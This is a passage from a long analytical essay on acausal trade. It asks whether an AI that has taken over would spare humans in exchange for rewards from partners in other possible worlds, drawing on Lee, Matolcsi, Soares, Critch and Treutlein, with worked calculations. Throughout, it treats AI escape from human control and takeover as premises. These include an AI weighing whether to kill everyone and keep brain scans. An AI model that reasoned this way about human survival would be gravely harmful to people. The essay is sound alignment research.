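The larger difficulty is that all 60 societies are human. Their members inherited much the same brain from the same ancestors, so their agreement can't show that separate evolutionary histories produce the same values.

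### From human values to distant ones

Oesterheld proposed starting with human values and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce them elsewhere. He was sure that extraterrestrials care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. He was also fairly confident that many of them care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate. The second example shows how hard it is to extend this reasoning to the weak agents in Lee's scheme, who may be innocent but can't reciprocate.

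In one study Oesterheld used, participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or success against climate change. Only the expectation that the change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether participants supported it today. Oesterheld suggested that people may think about distant civilisations much as they think about the distant future. He also looked at surveys of LessWrong members, because people who accept unusual decision theories seem more likely to cooperate with agents they can't meet. These members cared about animals considerably more than the average person in a Western country.

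He called such findings "very weak evidence" about what distant cooperators want. People who take up a strange idea early may differ from those who take it up later, and humans in general may differ from the distant cooperators.

The inference also depends on physics. Oesterheld says that, on conventional views of physics, almost everyone in the multiverse either evolved or descends from someone who did. But the descendants include AIs, whose goals may differ greatly from their makers' if goals are hard to program.

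This last point helps logical trade. If L is true and weaker minds can't control much cleverer ones, the rulers of other planets are mostly AIs that escaped their makers, and an agent can infer little about what they want from evolution. If L is false, the rulers are evolved creatures or machines that serve them. The evolutionary argument therefore works better for partners in the impossible world than for most of the powerful agents who really exist.

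### How much of human kindness was an accident

Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) argues against the hope that training will make AIs kind in roughly the way evolution made humans kind. Some evidence supports this hope. For example, sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, apparently because people are quite good at noticing who doesn't care about them.

Soares thinks kindness spread because it helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances and trust each other. Another species might get the same benefits from a reputation for honesty, from minds that are easy for others to read, or from merging completely with its allies. Even species that adopt some of their allies' goals could differ in how far they adopt them, how long they are patient, what they count as cheating, and how they deal with fakers. These differences could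 produce something that humans wouldn't recognise as kindness. Soares therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect human kindness in other minds just because humans have it.

He also thinks empathy may depend on a shortcut in the human brain. People seem to understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can be painful. A mind with a different design might predict another's pain accurately without feeling any.

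Finally, kindness may not survive reflection. A creature might notice that it is kind only to those it can see, and resolve the inconsistency by giving up kindness instead of extending it. This matters for trade because a partner who gives up resources in exchange for mercy in a world it can never see must have extended its kindness.

Soares's argument is weaker against Lee than against the hope it was written to counter, because most of its examples concern AIs, which are probably less like us than an evolved social animal would be. The argument also applies to cruelty, since enjoying someone's pain seems to require some interest in what they feel, and a mind without empathy is more likely to be indifferent. If Soares is right, fewer evolved rulers will reward either mercy or torture.

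An AI could have reason to be merciful even if most evolved rulers are indifferent to how it behaves. Suppose, using invented figures, that one evolved ruler in 1,000 would reward mercy, one in 10,000 would reward harshness equally, and the rest don't care. Mercy then leads by 9 in 10,000. If the reward is a tenth of its world, the AI in Lee's scheme needs a lead of only one in 100 million to justify giving up a billionth of that world. It should therefore be merciful if it thinks there is more than about a one in 90,000 chance that its fate depends on a ruler from this population.

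### What survives a change of logic

Some of evolutionary theory is pure mathematics, which might seem to make it a safe guide to other worlds. The clearest example is the equation that George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be how kind a parent is, and *w* its number of offspring divided by the average number. The change in average kindness from one generation to the next is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

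The covariance is positive if kinder parents have more offspring. The other term is the average difference in kindness between parents and their offspring, with larger families counting for more.

Suppose half the parents are kind (*z* = 1), half are not (*z* = 0), and offspring always inherit their parents' value of *z*. If kind parents have 0.9 times the average number of offspring, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the kind share falls from 50% to 45%. If they have 1.1 times the average, the share rises to 55%, and the equation is correct in both cases.

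Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the equation follows from definitions alone and does not predict which way a population will change. It holds wherever ordinary arithmetic does, whether a species becomes crueller or kinder. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. But an AI guessing what its partners want needs a prediction, as someone betting on the match does, and the equation does not provide one.

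To predict kindness, the AI needs facts about how creatures live, such as whether they raise their young, meet the same neighbours again and can catch cheats. Most of these facts could stay the same in a near logical counterfactual, where only the difficulty of controlling AI changes. Evolved partners then remain plausible, but the earlier doubts about their kindness still apply. This case is the most favourable to Lee, and he aims for it in his narrower version by changing only the odds of a takeover.

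In his example of a universe where pigs rule, the pigs would still have evolved and would probably still favour their relatives, but surveys of humans would be little help in guessing what else they want.

If arithmetic is different in the other world, an agent has no basis for using evolution to infer what the other side wants. Natural selection favours whoever leaves more surviving offspring, and that comparison depends on counting. Where 2 + 2 = 5, a parent with two sons and two daughters has both four children and five, so nobody can say whether a neighbour with five has more.

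The testers in a Karma Test live in a world with ordinary arithmetic and may well have evolved, but the ruler can't be sure they haven't edited its reasoning about evolution too.

### What would have to replace evolution

Because of Matolcsi's objection, the AI needs a prior over partners that doesn't assume they evolved. It would have to assign weights to the different ways logic might have been, and describe how minds arise in each and which minds gain power. It would also have to specify what those minds want for weak agents who can't offer anything in return, how much they would give up for it, and whether they would still want it after long reflection or after handing power to successors. Nobody has proposed such a prior.

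The AI might try to manage with the part it understands. Let *e* be the probability that its partner evolved. Let *K* be the average reward that evolved partners offer for mercy, minus what they offer for harshness, and let *U* be the same difference for all other partners. Mercy pays if

*eK* + (1 − *e*)*U*

is greater than what mercy costs. Suppose *e* is 10% and *K* is 2% of the AI's world. Evolved partners then contribute 0.2% of a world, far more than the billionth that Lee asks for. If *U* is zero, Matolcsi's strange beings make no difference. But if they lean towards harshness by only a little more than 0.22% of a world on average, they cancel the whole benefit.

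Matolcsi argues that nobody knows *U*. One could set it to zero on the grounds that, without any information, a wish for mercy is as likely as a wish for harm. But that is an assumption about beings whose origins are unknown, and the AI would need a reason to prefer it to assuming that one wish is slightly more likely than the other.

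## Finding partners step by step, and whether they would agree on kindness

In the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, Matolcsi suggested that a victorious AI could start by trading with winners who share most of its history, and turn to stranger worlds once those deals are in place. He credited the view largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had written a post about something similar, but Matolcsi didn't think it explained the idea very well, and he called his own comment confusing. The proposal is a short sketch, and several of its steps need filling in.

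### From the release of ChatGPT to other logics

The sketch relies on focal points, or Schelling points, which are options that parties who cannot communicate each expect the others to pick. In the economist Thomas Schelling's best-known example, two strangers have to meet in New York without having arranged a time or place, and many people choose Grand Central Station at noon.

Matolcsi wanted the winners to find a small set of worlds that nearly all of them would recognise as the natural one to trade within. He suggested the branches that have split since ChatGPT's release, which he took as the start of the race to build powerful AI. Various groups of humans win in some of these branches, and various AIs win in others. Once these winners have made their deals and "learned to live together", their coalition can trade with branches that split earlier, then worlds where some empirical fact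 such as a law of physics is different, and finally worlds where logic is different.

| Worlds in the set | What the members must agree on | What each member must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Branches that split after ChatGPT's release | The starting date | Which companies, governments and AIs could have won, given a history they all share |
| Branches that split earlier | How far back to go | Societies with other leaders and inventions, and the AIs they would build |
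| Worlds with different physics | Which laws to consider, and how much weight each deserves without branches to supply it | Whether minds arise there, and what they want |
| Worlds with different logic | Which false theorems to suppose, and what else changes with them | Minds in a world that the predictor's own mathematics rules out |

The winners don't all have to choose the same date, because their sets of branches would still overlap. A branch that split in 2023, for example, also split after 2017. But the date affects the exchange rate. Suppose humans keep control in 1% of the branches that split since 2022 and in 10% of those that split since 1950. Human winners who count from 1950 will expect to give a little over 9 planets for each planet spared, while an AI that counts from 2022 will ask for more than 99.

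Starting small helps because, if the first members all adopt the same compromise between their goals, outsiders have to predict only that compromise rather than each winner's wishes. This advantage depends on the outsiders guessing how the members grouped themselves, which becomes harder the stranger the outsiders are.

Finding partners step by step may also leave out weak agents. If human control is as rare as Soares feared, the first coalition will consist almost entirely of AIs, and their compromise will give human survival almost no weight. Wiser humans in earlier branches might add to that weight, but not if L is true, because humans then lose in those branches too.

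### A rule for anyone who might meet someone stronger

A wide coalition would agree on kindness more easily if all its members shared a reason for it. A LessWrong writer proposed one in 2024, called "super-cooperation". However strong an agent is, it may one day face a stronger one. If it cooperates with weaker agents, it can hope that the stronger agent follows the same rule. The writer expected an alliance built on this rule to have more members than any other, and to entrust the most power to those who help the most agents.

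A commenter asked whether humans reliably trade with mosquitoes or buffalo, and what would hold the alliance together when its members disagree. The writer answered that the alliance would need to investigate very carefully who had cooperated in the past. Agents in separate worlds can't investigate each other, so they would have to rely on prediction. The commenter remained unconvinced because the argument didn't match how they had seen powerful people behave.

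The rule also suits some agents much better than others. Suppose an AI gives up one planet to weaker agents and thinks that, with probability *p*, a stronger agent will leave it one planet. If it values every planet equally, as a paperclip maximiser does, it loses one planet and expects to gain only *p* planets, so it should refuse unless *p* is 1. An agent with diminishing returns may accept, as the humans do in the ordinary bargain. For the paperclip maximiser to accept, the stronger agent would have to be much richer. If everyone gives up the same fraction and the stronger agent owns a thousand times as much, the AI would receive a thousand planets for each one it gives, and *p* would only have to be above one in a thousand.

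An agent that knows it is the strongest has no reason to show mercy, since no stronger agent could show it any. The agent just below can foresee this, so it expects no mercy and has no reason to show any, and the same reasoning continues down the chain. The rule therefore works only while agents are unsure who is strongest, and Lee's tests are supposed to create that doubt. "Obey the strong and take from the weak" is also an easy rule to find, and an agent that expects everyone above it to follow that rule gains nothing by being kind.

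### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch (2023) argued that separate civilisations should think less about one-to-one trades and more about norms that nearly all of them could support. A civilisation that produces something many partners value earns a reward from all of them at once. Civilisations can also influence what others tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. What is common becomes a focal point for what everyone regards as right, and vice versa. Critch thought moral philosophers had long been doing something like this.

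Agreement on a norm might seem to require each civilisation to simulate the others simulating it, and so on without end. Critch pointed out that a short proof can replace the simulations. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group follows the norm, and write □*x* for "*x* has a proof". Suppose the members all follow the norm if someone can prove that a proof of *x* would lead to *x*. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. A result called Payor's lemma then gives *x* in six steps:

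1. If *x* is true, "□*x* → *x*" is true, since a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. So a proof of *x* would yield a proof of "□*x* → *x*".
3. By the members' rule, a proof of "□*x* → *x*" leads to *x*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, a proof of *x* leads to *x*. This is "□*x* → *x*" itself.
5. The steps so far are a proof of that statement.
6. By the members' rule again, *x* is true, so everyone follows the norm.

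Nothing here depends on L, so partners in a near logical counterfactual could follow the same steps. They would still have to know that the others had adopted the rule, which the lemma doesn't establish. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also doubted that such proofs are the right model, since searching for proofs is intractable and the results don't extend naturally beyond simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

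Critch's main candidate for a common norm is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He thought such norms might be widespread because moral beings can't exist or function without boundaries.

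This norm is weaker than kindness, but it resolves some of Matolcsi's questions better than "be kind to all weaker agents" does. A being that doesn't exist yet has no boundary to respect, so the norm gives an AI no reason to replace humans with a larger number of happy programs. A rock can't consent or refuse, so the norm doesn't seem to cover rocks either. An AI can also follow the norm without working out what humans enjoy. However, the norm doesn't settle where humans' boundary lies, such as whether an AI that leaves Earth untouched may still take its sunlight.

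Critch expected norms to be reasonably easy to discover, because nearly everyone would object to rules that nobody could find in time. But he warned readers not to treat his essay as a solution to AI safety. People already break plenty of norms, and he strongly suspected that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the acausal ones.

The reviewer also questioned whether even an AI that obeyed these norms would be nice to humans. The argument for mutual restraint is weaker for agents that have little to fear from others. Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or their treatment of animals may already make them defectors whom others may mistreat in turn. The norms could also reflect circumstances that humans don't know about. For example, perhaps most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals, and humans constantly break a norm against them.

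*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, turns the search for such norms into a game. A very diverse population of intelligent beings receives a moral question, and each tries to give the answer that the others will give. They can use only the question itself and general knowledge of the pressures under which civilisations survive and grow.

The answer depends on who is playing. One reader gave the example of an AI model that, when asked where to meet in Paris, suggested the Eiffel Tower in English but the square of Notre-Dame in French. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a critic imagined a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders. It might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer, but it would find the question unnatural. The critic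 expected more natural agreement if the question were split, with stealing from insiders judged bad and stealing from outsiders judged good. "Be kind to the weak" has the same problem, since the people an AI has just defeated are outsiders to it.

The post's author also accepted that a norm can exist even if practically no one follows it. Kindness could then be the answer everyone expects in the game while nobody rewards it. That wouldn't be enough for a deal that protects the weak, which needs partners who act on the norm.

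### Offers from partners who don't exist

When Soares and Matolcsi discussed the ordinary bargain in 2024, Soares anticipated that someone might propose partners who don't exist. He joked about non-existent aliens who telephone an AI and ask whether it has ever worried that it doesn't exist. If it doesn't, then perhaps the aliens do, and they will reward it handsomely for giving the humans a pleasant ending. He noted that most people worry little about not existing and doubted that AIs would worry more.

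His more serious point was that admitting such partners greatly increases competition. An AI that listens to impossible friends of humanity must also listen to impossible beings who want the Sun for something else. Most of them, like the staple maximiser in the ordinary bargain, have no special interest in Earth and won't give up much for it. But a wider coalition includes a wider range of bidders, and a single bidder with a special interest in Earth and enough weight could outbid the humans' friends.

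The friends also have to divide their resources among more candidates. Suppose human winners own 10^22 stars and spend one in ten million of them, or 10^15 stars, on rescues. If they can't tell which of 2^50 possible civilisations lost, they have less than one star for each. In the ordinary bargain, they could avoid this by randomly choosing which AI to pay, using the same probabilities with which physics produces AIs. No physical process produces victors in impossible worlds, so there are no correct probabilities to copy. Soares thought that considering non-existent partners probably made it unworkable to direct payment to one particular AI.

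### Losing twice to the same doubt

Armstrong's series on acausal trade describes a "double decrease", another way that doubt about whether partners exist reduces trade. An agent that is less sure its partner exists expects less in return for its help, so it gives less. Its partner has the same doubt and also gives less, so the return falls a second time.

For a small example, suppose that two agents reason alike and that helping the other by *x* units costs *x*²/20, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If both are certain that the other exists, each gains *x* − *x*²/20. The best level is 10 units, for a profit of 5. If each gives the other only a probability *p* of existing, the expected profit is

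*px* − *x*²/20,

which is greatest when *x* is 10*p*, and is then 5*p*². At a probability of one half, they give 5 units each and expect a profit of 1.25. At one tenth they give 1 unit and expect 0.05. The chance of a partner has fallen to a tenth, and the profit to a hundredth.

An agent could avoid the second fall by being updateless about its own existence. It would then also multiply the cost by *p*, because it bears that cost only if it exists, and 10 units would again be the best level. This reply wouldn't have satisfied Armstrong, who saw no reason for an agent to accept deals that it could have made only before it existed.

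Widening the coalition brings in less probable partners, which worsens the double decrease in two-party trades. But shared norms can reverse it. Suppose there are ten possible partners, each with a one in ten chance of existing, and a single act of help benefits all of them equally. If they all do the same, each agent expects 10 × 0.1 × *x* in return, and the best level of help goes back to 10 units, with a profit of 5. This gives solid support to Critch's preference for widely valued goods, provided that mercy is one of them.

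Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a related point about people who share power in a single world. In its illustration, people get 1 unit of utility each if they spend their resources on things only they value, and 1,000 each if they all fund something everyone values. Rescuing defeated peoples could be a public good of this kind. Suppose a rescue uses up one star, and each of a thousand kind civilisations values it at a hundredth of a star. None would give up a whole star for it, but together they value it at ten stars. Each would prefer the others to contribute, and they can't sign a contract across worlds. They can overcome this only if each expects the others to reason as it does, so that refusing to contribute would mean nobody contributes.

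### Judgments that reality never corrects

That expectation is hard to justify. In the trade between T and S, each loses 1 by helping and gains 10 if the other helps, so each should help only if doing so raises the probability that the other helps by more than 0.1. If T estimates the increase at 0.3 and S estimates it at 0.05, T will help but S won't, and T will lose 1 and gain nothing. Soto argued that nothing may ever make two such estimates converge.

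Powerful agents should come to agree about mathematics, because anyone who gets a theorem wrong will eventually find out. But when an agent estimates what another agent would do if its own program gave each possible output, it can check only the estimate for the output it actually gives. Soto compared the other estimates to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were 9.

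In Soto's main example, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She studies his program, decides that he would probably react badly, and drops the plan. But Bob had concluded that he would reciprocate. They fail to cooperate, and neither learns of a mistake, because Alice never made the commitment. They could go on missing deals like this forever. Soto noted that even agents using logical induction can get stuck this way while their beliefs about mathematics keep improving.

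He considered several remedies. Talking may not help, because Bob has to judge from Alice's words what she would do if he answered differently. An agent that switches to cooperation based on proofs, as in Payor's lemma, has to work out what the other would do after the switch. Agents could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, but random acts can break up a partnership that already works, and an agent that never hears from its partner can't learn from the experiment.

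Soto was still fairly optimistic. He expected distant superintelligences to develop similar enough habits of thought, and put the chance that differences in these habits would cause failure at about 20% if coordinating was their only aim. But he was writing about agents in the same mathematical universe, who all learn by predicting the same theorems. A coalition that includes worlds with different logics can't rely on this shared training. If only L is different, most theorems are the same and habits might still converge, but there is no reason to expect this where arithmetic is different.

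### Agreeing on the shares

Even partners who trust each other's judgment have to divide the gains. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* wondered whether its norms were the same as evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents treat their own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere also cooperate. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models this cooperation as a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

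One of his results supports Oesterheld's view that all cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of goals, because otherwise they miss possible gains. For example, suppose one agent must give up three paperclips to produce one more unit of human welfare, while another must give up only one paperclip. If the first produces one unit less welfare and the second one unit more, total welfare stays the same and there are two extra paperclips.

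The agents still need to choose the weights. Treutlein argues against settling the compromise indirectly by putting every goal on a common scale, say from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and adding them up. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution might be a better focal point. It maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Measuring one side's goal in different units doesn't change the result, so the parties needn't compare units.

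Suppose an AI and some humans have 100 stars to divide and get nothing without a deal. The AI values every star equally, while the humans' utility is the square root of the number of stars they get. If the humans get *x* stars, the Nash solution maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*), which gives them about 33. Maximising the sum of the two utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1, gives them 25. Both rules are reasonable, and agents who can't communicate might follow different ones.

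Treutlein also shows that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, every agent does as well as it can, given what its own choice indicates about the others' choices. This makes the solution stable, but many other compromises are stable in the same sense, so stability doesn't determine which one to choose. His toy examples confirm that the gains from trade shrink as an agent's belief in its partner falls.

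A wider coalition makes it harder to choose each member's share. The Nash solution depends on what everyone would have without a deal, and the AI would have to know this even for people whose world its mathematics rules out. The solution also rewards anyone who can make the others worse off if there is no deal, so some writers have looked for rules that resist threats. None of these rules counts the defeated as bargainers, so they receive something only if one of the bargainers values their survival.

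### Can the weak wait?

In the discussion of *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, Matolcsi's main complaint about Lee's proposal was that it "immediately jumps to the end of the process". Lee answered that an AI may well want to start with nearby worlds, but that people can debate the trades in any order. He claimed only that the AI should eventually make the trade he proposed.

The order of trades matters to weak agents if they may not survive until the last one. When L is true, the coalition may find nobody willing to offer anything in return for protecting humans until it reaches worlds with different logics. By then the AI may have long since turned Earth into space probes. It will probably also have proved L, in which case it will have a reason to trade only if it still follows a prior from before the proof.

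An AI with foresight could keep the humans alive in case it later finds a partner who would reward it for this. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* of finding one who would give it a tenth of a world. It could also kill everyone and keep scans of their brains running, which would earn a fifth as much on Matolcsi's scale of rewards. Sparing the living then adds four-fifths of the reward, or 0.08*q* of a world in expectation. If a year's delay loses one part in 100 million of a world, the AI should spare them only when *q* is above about one in eight million, and otherwise keep the scans and wait.
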